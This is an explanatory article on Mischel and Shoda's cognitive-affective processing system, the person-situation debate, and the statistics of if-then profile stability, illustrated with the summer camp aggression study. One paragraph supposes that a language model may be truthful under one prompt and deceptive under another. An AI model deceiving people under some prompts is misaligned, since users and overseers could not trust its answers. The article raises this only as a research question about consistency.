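# If-then behavioral signatures and the cognitive-affective processing system model of personality

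## Traits, situations and the dispute over consistent behavior

An if-then behavioral signature is a stable pattern in how a person's behavior changes from one kind of situation to another. A boy has such a signature if, week after week, he turns aggressive when an adult warns him but is friendlier than most when another child approaches him. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, psychologists at Columbia University, built a theory of personality on this idea. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), they described a personality as a stable network of thoughts, feelings, expectations and goals, different parts of which become active in different situations. The same network can therefore lead a person to do X in situation A and Y in situation B. Psychologists now call the model the cognitive-affective processing system, or CAPS.

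Most personality tests are based on the common-sense assumption that an honest child is honest in the classroom, on the sports field and at home. From the 1920s on, researchers who followed the same children across settings found that their behavior was much less consistent than that. Psychologists have argued ever since about what this inconsistency means, and the theory came out of that dispute.

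### Traits, ranks and individuals

A trait is a general tendency to behave in a certain way, and researchers can rank people by how strongly they show it. The psychologist David Funder points out in *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of his personality textbook (W. W. Norton), that almost everybody talks more at a party than in line at the motor vehicle office. But talkativeness is still a trait if the people who talk most at the party also tend to talk most in the line. Cross-situational consistency is the extent to which people keep the same rank on a behavior from one situation to another, expressed as a correlation.

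In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher John Doris writes that calling a person honest or shy implies that the person will show the behavior with a probability markedly above chance in circumstances that bear on the trait. If nearly everyone at a gathering is gregarious, one guest's gregariousness is weak evidence that the guest is outgoing. An observer learns more where the setting discourages the behavior and people differ. Doris also distinguishes consistency across different situations from stability over repeated trials of the same one. A girl who changes her answers every time she marks her own spelling test, but never lies about her time in a race, is stable in each setting and inconsistent between them.

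In nomothetic research, psychologists compare all individuals on the same dimensions. Idiographic research examines how a single individual's thoughts, feelings and actions fit together, whether or not anyone else's are organized the same way. A nomothetic researcher might report that Anna is more honest than 70 percent of her class, while an idiographic researcher might notice that she lies only to protect her brother. Cross-situational consistency is a nomothetic measure because it depends on how people rank within a group.

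### How large is a correlation of .30?

Nearly every finding in the dispute is a correlation, and much of the disagreement was about how to interpret correlations. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means that one set doesn't help predict the other, and a negative value means that high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other.

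Suppose an examiner tests 200 children for cheating on a vocabulary test and on a puzzle. Of the 100 who cheated more on the vocabulary test, about 50 will also be in the half that cheated more on the puzzle if the correlation is zero, and all 100 will be if it is 1. For a correlation of .30, Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, calculate 65 by multiplying the correlation by 100, halving the result and adding 50. This rule suits either-or outcomes, such as surviving an illness or dying of it. For scores that vary by degree, such as amounts of cheating, they give a closer approximation in a footnote, dividing by three instead of two, which makes 60. For a correlation of .20, dividing by three gives about 57, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

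Psychologists often square a correlation to get the share of variance explained, where variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. A correlation of .30 becomes 9 percent. Funder and Ozer think this practice is misleading and borrow an example in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates .45 with the total winnings and the dime's correlates .89, which correctly reflects that a dime is worth twice as much. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 percent, which makes the dime look four times as important. However, the squares add up to 100 percent, which is useful for dividing behavior into parts.

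### Children's honesty and boys at camp

American schools in the 1920s taught character as a list of virtues, assuming that a child who learned honesty in class would be honest everywhere else. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, two professors at Teachers College, Columbia University, tested this assumption. For their volume on deceit, published in 1928, 10,865 pupils took part for an average of four hours each. The pupils came from 23 school populations, including expensive private schools, crowded city schools and an orphanage. Fairchild's (2006) doctoral thesis on the study's influence in education describes their methods in detail.

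Hartshorne and May wanted each test to feel like ordinary school life and to leave an exact record. In one, a class took a vocabulary test, and the researchers copied every paper before the next session. The pupils then got their papers back with an answer key and scored them without supervision. The researchers could find every answer a child had changed by comparing each paper with its copy. In another test, children were supposed to work a puzzle with their eyes shut. For one set of wooden blocks, the chance of three successes in a row without looking was 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed it had almost certainly looked.

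To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles containing a dime that seemed to belong to a puzzle the class was not using. Pupils later returned their boxes to a large receptacle at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes by seat, so they could check afterward who had kept the money. The full set of tests offered 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. It also included questions that tempted children to lie, some about whether they had cheated.

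Hartshorne and May found that a child's conduct on one honesty test only weakly predicted the same child's conduct on another. Reviews of the study usually put the average correlation between two of the tests at a little over .20. Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait, and they called their alternative the doctrine of specificity. It holds that a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations and on how far the child understands what the act implies. As an example, they wrote that many a boy has separate vocabularies for Sunday school, the dinner table and the alley, and "never mixes them."

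Some of their own results are hard to reconcile with so strong a doctrine. They reported that honesty was associated with intelligence and with a family's social position, and that deception ran in families. A child has the same intelligence and upbringing in the classroom and on the playground. If such influences lower cheating in many settings, scores on the tests must correlate at least weakly, as a correlation of .20 shows they did. They were more careful about the scope of the tests, claiming to have measured deceit only "in the types of situations studied."

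Theodore Newcomb looked for the same kind of consistency in outgoing and withdrawn behavior. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts his 1929 study, which followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp. The daily records covered specific behaviors, such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals and how much he worked or played alone. The average correlation between behavior in different situations was about .14, and the most common value was zero. With a correlation of .14, a prediction that a boy will fall in the same half of the ranking in a second situation as in the first is right about 55 times in 100. The result shocked Newcomb, who later left the field for social psychology.

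However, daily records of remembered incidents are rough measurements, and random measurement error pushes correlations toward zero. The boys' true consistency was probably higher than .14, though nobody could tell from that figure how much higher.

### What Mischel claimed in 1968

Other researchers repeatedly found similar numbers. Mischel (1968) reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment*, which set off the person-situation debate. He criticized both trait theorists and followers of Freud. According to Bay Path University's *Basic Constructs in Mischel's Social Learning Theory*, he argued that both groups infer a lasting structure inside the person from a few responses and expect it to shape behavior across situations. Mischel found that intellectual ability, school achievement and cognitive style were fairly consistent, but he found little evidence that moral behavior, dependency,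 aggression or attitudes were consistent from one situation to another.

The number people remember from the book is .30, which Mischel called the "personality coefficient." As Funder and Ozer read him, he treated it as the upper limit on how well trait measures predict behavior, and added that a correlation of that size accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance. The social psychologist Richard Nisbett raised the limit to .40 in 1980. In the debate, the figure came to stand for two different correlations, one between a personality score and what a person does, and the other between what a person does in one situation and in another. The first can be low even when the second is high, because people who behave quite consistently may still describe themselves inaccurately on a questionnaire.

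Mischel called broad traits "untenable," but Doris points out that in the same book he also acknowledged that experience and genetic makeup produce "vast individual differences" among people. Mischel's position does not imply that everyone acts alike in a given situation or that behavior is random. He wanted psychologists studying personality to consider what a situation had come to mean to the individual, which can differ from one person to the next.

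Many readers took a simpler message from the book. Funder's W. W. Norton chapter summarizes its answer to how important personality is as "not much," and many personality psychologists saw the book as an attempt to do away with their field. Mischel wrote in 2004 that they had misread him, and that his complaint was that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. His account deserves some caution because he gave it 36 years later, when he had a new theory to recommend, but the sentence about individual differences supports it.

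Doris draws a stronger conclusion from the evidence than Mischel did. He accepts that people have lasting dispositions but thinks most of them are "local," tied to circumstances so particular that someone may reliably help in one situation and reliably fail to help in another that looks much the same. On his view, a personality is a loose collection of such dispositions, some good and some bad. Doris and the later CAPS theorists disagree about whether anything organizes the collection.

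### Situations on the same scale

Some critics of traits argued that if personality explains so little, the situation must explain the rest. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer tested this claim by converting the results of famous experiments on situational effects into correlations. The correlations were all close in size to the supposed ceiling for personality. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter ordered people to give another person electric shocks, the isolation of the victim correlated .42 with obedience, and the closeness of the authority figure correlated .36. Being in a hurry correlated −.39 with stopping to help someone in distress, and the number of bystanders correlated −.38. In an experiment on attitude change, the size of the incentive correlated −.36 with the change.

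Broader surveys have since produced lower figures. Funder and Ozer cite two reviews, one of social psychology and one of personality research, that each found an average effect of .21. Both averages are probably too high, since striking results are more likely to be published. For comparison, the correlation between a place's elevation and its average temperature is −.34, which few people would call negligible.

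The reply refutes the claim that situations are strong where traits are weak. It does not show that people are more consistent, because Newcomb's correlation of .14 stays the same whatever Milgram's results come to on that scale. Funder and Ozer also object to readers who concluded from their figures that situations are unimportant too. If one measured trait and one measured feature of a situation each correlate at .40 or below with behavior, much of the remaining variation could come from measurement error, unmeasured influences, and the way a particular person interprets a particular situation.

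### Epstein's answer: take the average

Most trait psychologists adopted Seymour Epstein's answer, which was that a single act is a poor sample of a person's behavior, just as a single question is a poor exam. In 1979 Epstein showed that people's average behavior over 14 days correlated at .80 to .90 with their average over another 14 days, far above any personality coefficient. But a person's meals, classes and companions are much the same from one two-week period to the next, so these correlations reflect stability over time as well as consistency between situations.

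The effect of averaging follows from a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Let r be the average correlation between single situations, and let n be the number of situations that go into each average. The correlation between averages over two separate sets of n situations is then

r_n = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = .20 and n = 20, the numerator is 4 and the denominator is 1 + 19 × .20 = 4.8, which gives .83. Even when behavior correlates only weakly from one situation to the next, people's averages over one set of 20 situations rank them in nearly the same order as their averages over another 20.

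A child's score in a situation can be split into a part that the child brings to every situation and a remainder specific to that one. If the remainders in different situations are unrelated and the total variance is set at 1, a correlation of .20 between situations means that the common part has a variance of .20 and the remainder .80. Averaging over 20 situations leaves the common part unchanged, but the remainders largely cancel, so their variance falls to .80 / 20 = .04. The common part then accounts for .20 / .24, or .83, of the variance in the average.

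| Situations in each average | Starting from r = .14 | Starting from r = .20 | Starting from r = .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .14 | .20 | .30 |
| 2 | .25 | .33 | .46 |
| 5 | .45 | .56 | .68 |
| 10 | .62 | .71 | .81 |
| 20 | .77 | .83 | .90 |

On these figures, even Newcomb's boys would have kept their rank order fairly well if Newcomb had compared their averages over one set of 20 situations with their averages over another. Small effects add up in the same way elsewhere. Funder and Ozer cite the psychologist Robert Abelson's calculation that a baseball player's batting skill correlates only about .056 with the outcome of a single turn at bat. A regular player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many turns the gap between good and poor hitters can decide which teams reach the playoffs.

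Averaging helps much less in predicting a single act. By the arithmetic above, a child's average over 20 situations correlates only .41 with the same child's behavior in one further situation, and averaging over more situations cannot raise that figure above .45, the square root of .20. The .83 correlation between averages and the .20 correlation between single situations are compatible, so each camp could correctly cite its own number. Funder argues in the W. W. Norton chapter that the long run usually matters more, because someone choosing a roommate or an employee needs to know how the person will act in general. Mischel and Shoda accept that averages are useful and compare them to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who studied only such averages would understand little of what makes the weather change and could not say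 much about tomorrow's weather.

### Bem and Allen: consistent people and inconsistent ones

In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed another way to resolve the dispute. A researcher who ranks everybody on friendliness assumes that this category fits everybody. For some people, they argued, the situations that the researcher groups under friendliness do not belong together, and those people look inconsistent because the category does not fit them. On their account, only some people are consistent on any given trait, and trait scores should predict behavior only for those people.

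Bem and Allen asked students at Stanford University how much their friendliness varied from one situation to another. They then compared several measures of each student's friendliness, including reports from parents and a peer and the student's behavior with strangers. The measures correlated .57 on average among students who said their friendliness varied little, compared with .27 among those who said it varied a lot. The idea that people differ in how consistent they are brought idiographic thinking into nomothetic research and attracted wide interest, but William Chaplin and Lewis Goldberg repeated the study in 1984 and could not reproduce the difference.

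The proposal would have been incomplete even if the result had held, because it identifies the people whose behavior a trait predicts but does not explain the behavior of everyone else. A student who is always warm with friends and cold with strangers counts as inconsistent on friendliness, although anyone who knows the student could predict both behaviors.

### Noise or personality

The .80 that averaging shrinks to .04 presents the same difficulty. Part of that remainder is surely chance, such as a bad night's sleep, a noisy room or an observer's mistake. Another part could be the child's own stable way of responding to that situation, such as cheating whenever a parent will see the mark. The Spearman-Brown formula works equally well in either case, because it requires only that the remainders in different situations be unrelated. A high correlation between averages therefore does not show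 what the averaging removed.

Mischel gives the example of two people with the same average level of aggression. One is aggressive toward people he has power over and notably friendly toward those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. The average hides this difference. The contrast might be an accident if an observer sees it only once, but if it recurs at every observation, chance is no longer a good explanation, and the pattern becomes a clue to what each of them wants or fears.

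Mischel and Shoda grant that some of the variation in anyone's behavior is random. They ask whether anything enduring remains after removing the person's own average and the usual effect of each situation. To find out, researchers must observe the same people many times in the same kinds of situation and see whether each person's remaining deviations repeat, as random ones would not. Neither Hartshorne and May nor Newcomb had the records or computing for such a test, and the question was still open at the end of the 1970s.

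Researchers now also ask whether language models behave consistently across situations. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text it receives, including any instructions and questions, is called the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes how the model responds. A persona is the character the model answers as, such as a patient tutor. A model may be truthful under one prompt and deceptive under another. This difference could be random variation around a single general level of good or bad conduct, or a stable pattern specific to that model.

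## How an if-then profile is built and its stability measured

An if-then profile shows how much one person displays a behavior in each of a set of situations, relative to the usual level in that situation. A behavioral signature is a profile that recurs. Mischel and Shoda test for signatures with counts, averages and correlations, and a small invented example is enough to show the steps.

### From counts to a profile

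Suppose researchers record verbal aggression in a group of children who all meet the same four situations many times. Raw counts would mostly reflect how often each child met each situation, because a child who is teased 40 times has more chances to respond with an insult than one who is teased five times. The researchers therefore divide each count by the number of times the child met that situation. If Maya is teased 40 times and responds with an insult 24 times, her rate for that situation is 60 percent.

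Maya's rates also differ between situations partly because most children are ruder to someone who teases them than to someone who praises them. To remove this common pattern, Mischel and Shoda turn the rates into standard scores within each situation. They subtract the group's mean rate in that situation and divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the children's rates spread. A score of 0 is the group's mean for the situation, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

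| Situation | Group mean (standard deviation) | Maya's rate | Leo's rate | Maya's score | Leo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult warns the child | 20% (10) | 35% | 15% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| A peer teases the child | 40% (20) | 60% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| An adult praises the child | 4% (4) | 4% | 8% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| A peer approaches in a friendly way | 10% (6) | 7% | 19% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average score | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

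Maya and Leo, like the group as a whole, are most aggressive when a peer teases them. Because they share this pattern, their raw rates correlate .84 across the four situations, and an observer might think they are much alike. But their standard scores correlate −1. Compared with other children, Maya stands out most when an adult warns her, and Leo when a peer is friendly.

The method works only if people's scores differ within each situation. At the summer camp where Shoda and colleagues collected their data, only one child was physically aggressive after an adult's praise, so they could not compute profile stability for physical aggression across all their situations. Mischel and Shoda also warn that profiles will look unstable if researchers sort situations by features that mean nothing to the children. Low stability may therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong categories.

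### Elevation and shape

The elevation of Maya's profile is the average of her four scores, 0.5. Subtracting it from each score gives her profile's shape, (1.0, 0.5, −0.5, −1.0), in the order of the table. Leo's elevation is also 0.5, but his shape is (−1.0, −0.5, 0.5, 1.0).

Psychologists who study test scores had separated these components long before the camp studies. Budescu, who devised several measures of how far two profiles differ, credits Raymond Cattell with dividing a profile into level, scatter and shape in 1949. Scatter is how widely the scores spread around their average. If a third child's shape were (0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2), it would correlate perfectly with Maya's, even though that child's behavior hardly varies from one situation to another. A correlation between profiles ignores level and scatter, so researchers must report them separately.

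Another way to isolate the shape is to subtract averages without dividing by the standard deviation. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, gives the formula for the person-by-situation interaction, the part of behavior explained neither by the individual's average nor by the situation's usual effect:

interaction = score − person's average − situation's average + overall average

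In Lakey's example, three people rate their anxiety when giving a speech, on a first date and at a funeral. One of them scores 6, 5 and 9, for an average of 6.7. The situations average 4.3, 6.0 and 7.3, and the overall average is 5.9. This person's interactions are 0.9, −1.8 and 0.9. The 6 for the speech and the 9 at the funeral are equally unusual for this person once the formula allows for how anxious the others are in each situation, although the 9 looks far more remarkable.

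The formula comes from research on test reliability. If test questions replace situations, the interaction measures how much the ranking of people depends on which question they answer, and test designers treated this as measurement error. Lakey traces the change of view to Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt, who worked alongside the measurement theorist Lee Cronbach at the University of Illinois in the early 1960s. They realized that the same calculation, which they needed the university's supercomputer to run, could show how differently people react to situations. With only one score per person in each situation, however, the interaction also includes chance variation on that occasion, and separating the two requires a second set of observations.

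### Comparing two sets of occasions

Profile stability is the correlation between two profiles of the same person, each built from a separate set of occasions. If both profiles used the same occasions, they would share the same chance variation, and even pure noise would look stable.

Suppose that on the new occasions Maya's scores are 1.0, 1.4, −0.6 and 0.2. The average is again 0.5, so her new shape is (0.5, 0.9, −1.1, −0.3). Multiplying the old and new shapes situation by situation and adding the results gives

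(1.0 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.9) + (−0.5 × −1.1) + (−1.0 × −0.3) = 1.8

The correlation is this sum divided by the square root of the product of the two shapes' sums of squares, which are 2.50 and 2.36. The result is 1.8 / 2.43, or .74. Leo's new scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.0 and 1.1, and his profile stability is .27. Relative to the others, he is again most aggressive toward friendly peers, but the rest of his pattern has largely changed.

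To summarize a group, Mischel and Shoda average the children's correlations and test whether the mean is above zero. Before the test, they apply a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where correlations bunch together. Averaging Maya's and Leo's results this way gives .55, compared with a plain average of about .51. If the rises and falls in the profiles were only noise, the mean should be about zero.

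A child's profile may be stable in elevation, in shape, in both or in neither. Mischel, Shoda and Rodolfo Mendoza-Denton argue in *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* that people are consistent in both their overall levels and their profiles.

### Low consistency and stable profiles from the same data

The arithmetic of averaging split a child's score into a common part with a variance of .20 and a remainder with a variance of .80. Observing each situation more than once makes it possible to divide the remainder:

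score = individual's average + individual-by-situation part + noise

The scores are standard scores, which removes the usual effect of each situation. Suppose the three parts are unrelated and have variances of .20, .30 and .50, which add up to 1. The individual-by-situation part takes a new value in each situation but has the same value whenever that situation recurs, while the noise is new on every occasion.

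The correlation between two sets of scores depends on what they have in common. Children's scores in two different situations share only the individual averages, so the correlation is .20. Their scores in the same situation on two occasions also share the individual-by-situation part, so the correlation is .20 + .30 = .50.

Profile stability is a correlation within one individual, so that individual's average, which is the same at every point of the profile, does not affect it. The points differ because of the individual-by-situation component and noise, which have a combined variance of .80. Only the individual-by-situation component, with a variance of .30, recurs on the second set of occasions. The expected stability is therefore .30 / .80 = .375, though average stability will be slightly lower when profiles cover only a few situations.

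| Comparison | One occasion per score | Average of four occasions | Unlimited occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's scores in two different situations | .20 | .32 | .40 |
| Children's scores in the same situation, observed twice | .50 | .80 | 1.00 |
| One child's shape, from two sets of occasions | .375 | .71 | 1.00 |

With these variances, a researcher who correlated situations would correctly find about as little consistency as Hartshorne and May did, and one who correlated profiles from the same records would correctly find signatures. The table also shows why a profile's stability means little unless we know how many occasions went into each score. Averaging four occasions cuts the noise variance from .50 to .125 and nearly doubles the stability, without any change in the children.

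Zuroff et al. (2021), in *Beyond trait models of self-criticism and self-compassion*, apply the same kind of division to eight domains of the self instead of external situations. They use "signatures" for the person-by-situation part itself.

### How stable shapes limit consistency

The upper right figure in the table, .40, is the highest correlation between single situations that better measurement could reach. Averaging more occasions of the same situation removes noise but leaves the individual-by-situation part intact, so the limit is .20 / (.20 + .30) = .40. Averaging over many situations, as Epstein did, gives correlations above .40 because it shrinks the individual-by-situation part along with the noise.

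Mischel and Shoda cite Shoda's 1990 demonstration that stable patterns of this kind limit cross-situational consistency. If Maya's profile is higher for warnings than for friendly approaches, and Leo's shows the reverse, she must rank above him in one situation and below him in the other. The more often profiles cross like this, and the more reliably the crossings recur, the lower the correlation between situations must be.

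An equation in Asendorpf (1990), *The Measurement of Individual Consistency*, makes the connection exact. For two sets of standard scores with correlation r,

mean of (first score − second score)² = 2 × (1 − r)

If every child's standing moves by one standard deviation between two situations, some up and some down, the left side is 1 and r must be .50. Moves of 1.2 standard deviations lower r to .28. The equation is the same whether the moves are random or repeat every week, so a researcher cannot tell which is happening from a low correlation between situations.

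The ceiling on the correlation between situations depends on how much variance the stable shapes account for, so high profile stability does not by itself imply a low ceiling. If the individual-by-situation interaction had a variance of only .01 and researchers averaged away all the noise, profile stability would be perfect, yet the correlation between situations could still reach .20 / .21, or .95. A study of signatures should therefore report the size of the interaction as well as its stability.

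### What one child's correlation can show

Maya's correlation of .74 is based on only four pairs of numbers. If both of her shapes were normally distributed noise, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and she would reach .74 or more about 13 times in 100. Five situations, the number in the camp study, are only slightly better. About one child in five with no signature at all would have a profile stability above .50, and a single child's correlation would have to pass .88 to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. With three situations, chance correlations near −1 and 1 are more common than those near zero.

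Averaging over children avoids much of this problem. With five situations and pure noise, individual correlations have a standard deviation of .50, but the mean for 50 children has a standard error of .50 / √50, or about .07. A group mean of .20 would be almost three standard errors above zero. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure that a group contains stable profiles without being able to tell which children have them.

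The group mean also does not show how stability is distributed among the children. A mean of .375 could arise if every child's profile were moderately stable, or if some profiles were very stable and others had no stability at all. Asendorpf warns that people misread ordinary correlations in the same way. If shyness correlates .40 over a year in a group of preschool children, many may have been highly consistent and a few may have changed completely, but readers tend to assume that most were moderately consistent. Observing more situations, and more occasions of each, would make the figures for individual children more trustworthy.

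### A single trait can also produce stable profiles

Suppose that children differ on only one trait, aggressiveness, but that the trait shows more strongly in some situations than in others. Each child's standard score in a situation is then

score = loading × trait + noise

A situation's loading is the correlation between the trait and behavior in that situation. Suppose the loading is .9 when an adult warns the child, .6 when a peer teases and .3 when a peer is friendly. A child one standard deviation above average on the trait then has expected scores of (.9, .6, .3), with an elevation of .6 and a shape of (.3, 0, −.3). A child one standard deviation below average has expected scores of (−.9, −.6, −.3) and a shape of (−.3, 0, .3).

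The two children differ only in how much of one trait they have, but both profile shapes will recur on new occasions. An observer might note that the first child is especially aggressive when an adult warns her and the second is relatively aggressive when a peer is friendly, and wrongly infer that they have different fears or goals. Standard scores do not prevent this, because they equalize the total spread in each situation but not the trait's share of it. Stable profiles therefore do not rule out a single factor.

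*The Role of Grit in Organizational Performance During a Pandemic* summarizes trait activation theory, which holds that a trait's effect at work varies with the cues the work provides. People differ less in strong situations, which make clear demands, than in weak ones, which are ambiguous. In *Factor analytic modeling of within person variation in score profiles*, Davison, Kim and Close (2009) develop a way to read a factor's loadings as a pattern within a person, and conjecture that important traits are often expressed through such patterns.

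Schmitt, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model*, reach a similar result through the limits of behavior. Almost nobody is aggressive without provocation and almost everybody is under extreme provocation, so aggressive and peaceable people differ most in between. They compare this to the Rasch model, which test designers use to predict whether a person will solve a problem. Applied to aggression, the model gives

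probability of aggression = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the person's aggressiveness and d is how little the situation provokes. For two people with a = 1 and a = −1, the probabilities are 12 and 2 percent in a mild situation (d = 3), 73 and 27 percent in a moderate one (d = 0), and 98 and 88 percent in an extreme one (d = −3). The gap goes from 10 points to 46 and back to 10, a person-by-situation interaction that comes from one trait and one property of the situation.

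Such a trait would produce two patterns that researchers can look for. First, profile stability would depend on how far a child was from the average on the trait. With the loadings of .9, .6 and .3, and with everything else noise, stability would be only about .13 for a child one standard deviation from the average, about .38 for a child two standard deviations away, and zero for a child exactly at the average, whose expected profile is flat. Loadings that differed more would raise the first two figures, but stability would still depend on the child's distance from the average. Second, children at the same elevation would have the same expected profile shape.

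Maya and Leo break that last rule because their profiles have equal elevations and opposite shapes. If those shapes kept recurring, no single trait with fixed loadings could account for both. The caption of Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* describes a real pair of this kind from the camp, similar in overall verbal aggression but very different in the situations that set it off. However, two selected children are weak evidence, for the same reasons that any single profile is.

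A better test would compare everyone's shapes at once to see whether they differ in more than size and sign. *Segmented profile analysis (SEPA)* (Kim and Grochowalski, 2026) presents a method that could do this. It removes each individual's overall level and then applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of scores into a few basic patterns and gives each individual a weight on every pattern. If one trait with fixed loadings produced all the shapes, a single pattern would be enough, and the weights on it would rise or fall in step with elevation. A further pattern that reappeared on new occasions would be evidence against the single trait, but a critic of signatures could still explain it by two or three traits, each with its own uneven loadings.

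Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, measured five broad traits and people's reactions to standardized pictures and videos. The link between a trait and the matching reaction varied across situations, as the single-trait explanation requires, but this variation was smaller than the overall person-by-situation interaction. Uneven loadings on the measured traits therefore seem to explain only part of the differences in how people react, although unmeasured traits could explain more.

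## What observers recorded at a summer camp and a college

To find signatures, researchers have to watch the same people in the same kinds of situation repeatedly. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright did this at a residential summer camp and published their main analysis in 1994. Newcomb had also worked at a camp, but as Mischel points out, the later team had video cameras and computers. The children this team studied were aged 7 to 13 and were there to be treated for behavior problems, particularly aggression and poor self-regulation. Over six weeks, trained observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours, about four hours a day, while trying not to draw attention to themselves.

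### Choosing the situations

Earlier researchers had usually defined a situation by its place or activity, such as a dining hall or an arithmetic test. Mischel and Shoda call these nominal situations. Knowing that a boy is aggressive in woodworking every week doesn't help anyone predict what he will do elsewhere, and a single woodworking session may include both an insult and a compliment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* gives the example of a man who becomes defensive when he hears criticism, both at the bowling alley and at the office. The two settings look different to an observer, but they share the feature that matters to him, which is the criticism.

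The camp researchers began by finding out which features of situations the campers noticed. They asked children and staff to describe campers who were especially clear examples of the types of behavior common at the camp. They asked each speaker to tell everything about a child, "so I will know him as well as you do." The researchers recorded the answers and picked out the conditions that speakers attached to their statements, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses." They then used cluster analysis, a statistical method for sorting similar items into groups, to see what the conditions had in common.

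Two features stood out. One was whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and the other was whether the child was dealing with an adult counselor or another child. The researchers chose five situations that covered every combination of the two:

- a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child a time out, which meant a spell away from the group's activity
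- a peer approached the child in a friendly way
- an adult praised the child

All five could happen almost anywhere at the camp, and observers could record them objectively as they occurred.

This procedure reduced the risk that profiles would look unstable only because the categories meant nothing to the children. But it could not fit the categories to each child. If a boy minds only jokes about his glasses, the teasing category mixes insults that hurt him with others that don't, and his profile will look less stable than his reactions are. The choice of five situations also limits how far the results generalize. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) observe that work on situation-behavior profiles has suffered from the lack of a representative set of situations for sampling behavior. The five at the camp were familiar and important to the children, but nobody knew what share of a child's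 social life they covered.

### How stable the profiles were

As in the older studies, a child's rank in aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict the child's rank in another. According to Mischel, a child who was among the least aggressive when teased might be well known for getting angry when praised.

The researchers then built two profiles for each child from separate sets of occasions and correlated them. Mischel and Shoda report these average profile stabilities:

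| Behavior | All five situations | Three negative situations only |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not computed | .32 |

All four averages in the first column were significantly above zero, the value expected from pure noise. The average for prosocial talk (friendly or helpful conversation) was significant only at the .05 level, while the other three were significant at the stricter .01 level.

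The stability of .47 for verbal aggression means that a little under half of the variation in the shape of a typical profile recurred on the second set of occasions. Each profile used only part of the summer's records, so a profile built from all of them would be more dependable. If the two parts were equal in size, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an expected stability over the whole summer of .64 for verbal aggression but only .32 for prosocial talk. Even after 167 hours of observation, most of the rise and fall in a child's profile for prosocial talk would be due to chance.

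The three negative situations alone provide a harder test. Profiles over all five situations might be stable simply because some children react more strongly than others to the difference between pleasant and unpleasant encounters. That difference cannot explain a pattern across being teased, warned and sent out of a group, because all three are unpleasant. Mischel and Shoda describe the stabilities for these three situations as essentially as high as those for all five. This is true of verbal aggression and compliance, but the stability of whining profiles fell from .28 to .08, which suggests that they mostly reflected the difference between pleasant and unpleasant encounters.

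The correlation of .20 for prosocial talk was not significant, although .19 had been significant over five situations. This is probably because chance correlations vary more over three situations, with a standard deviation of about .71 instead of .50.

Verbal aggression gives the best evidence of signatures, because a single trait with uneven loadings would be unlikely to produce a figure as high as .47, though several traits together could come closer.

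Mischel and Shoda write that the patterns were stable in "a significant portion of the children," but group averages cannot show how large that portion was.

### Child 9 and Child 28

Mischel and Shoda illustrate this with two children's profiles for verbal aggression. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the camp average when warned by an adult, but below average when a peer made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other children, when a peer was friendly, and was not particularly aggressive after a warning. Macmillan describes the two children as similar in overall verbal aggression.

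A counselor who knew only the two children's overall scores might give them the same help. A counselor who had seen their profiles would probably start with how adults corrected Child 9 and what Child 28 thought other children wanted when they came over to play.

The first profile was much more stable than the second (correlations of .89 and .49). Because each correlation is based on only five situations, the first is barely significant by the usual standard and the second could easily be due to chance, so the case for signatures depends on the group averages.

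### What a treatment camp can show

A score of zero in these profiles is the average for children in treatment for behavior problems. Child 9 was far above that average when warned, and would presumably have been even further above the average at an ordinary camp. The sample probably also made signatures of aggression easier to detect, because researchers can estimate each child's rate in each situation fairly precisely when insults are frequent. Among children who hardly ever insult anyone, most rates would be close to zero, and their profiles would have little shape to measure.

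Some of the stability could be due to the children's surroundings, since they spent the six weeks in one place, largely with the same people. If one boy did most of the teasing a child endured, the child's reaction might recur because of that relationship and disappear the next summer. Some of the situations also depended on what the child had just done. An adult gives a time out to a child who is already misbehaving, so an insult that follows may continue an outburst that began before the time out.

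Mischel reports that the trained observers achieved high reliability, so careless recording is an unlikely explanation. Their agreement is less of a safeguard against shared expectations, since two observers who both think a child is hostile to adults may both hear an ambiguous remark as an insult.

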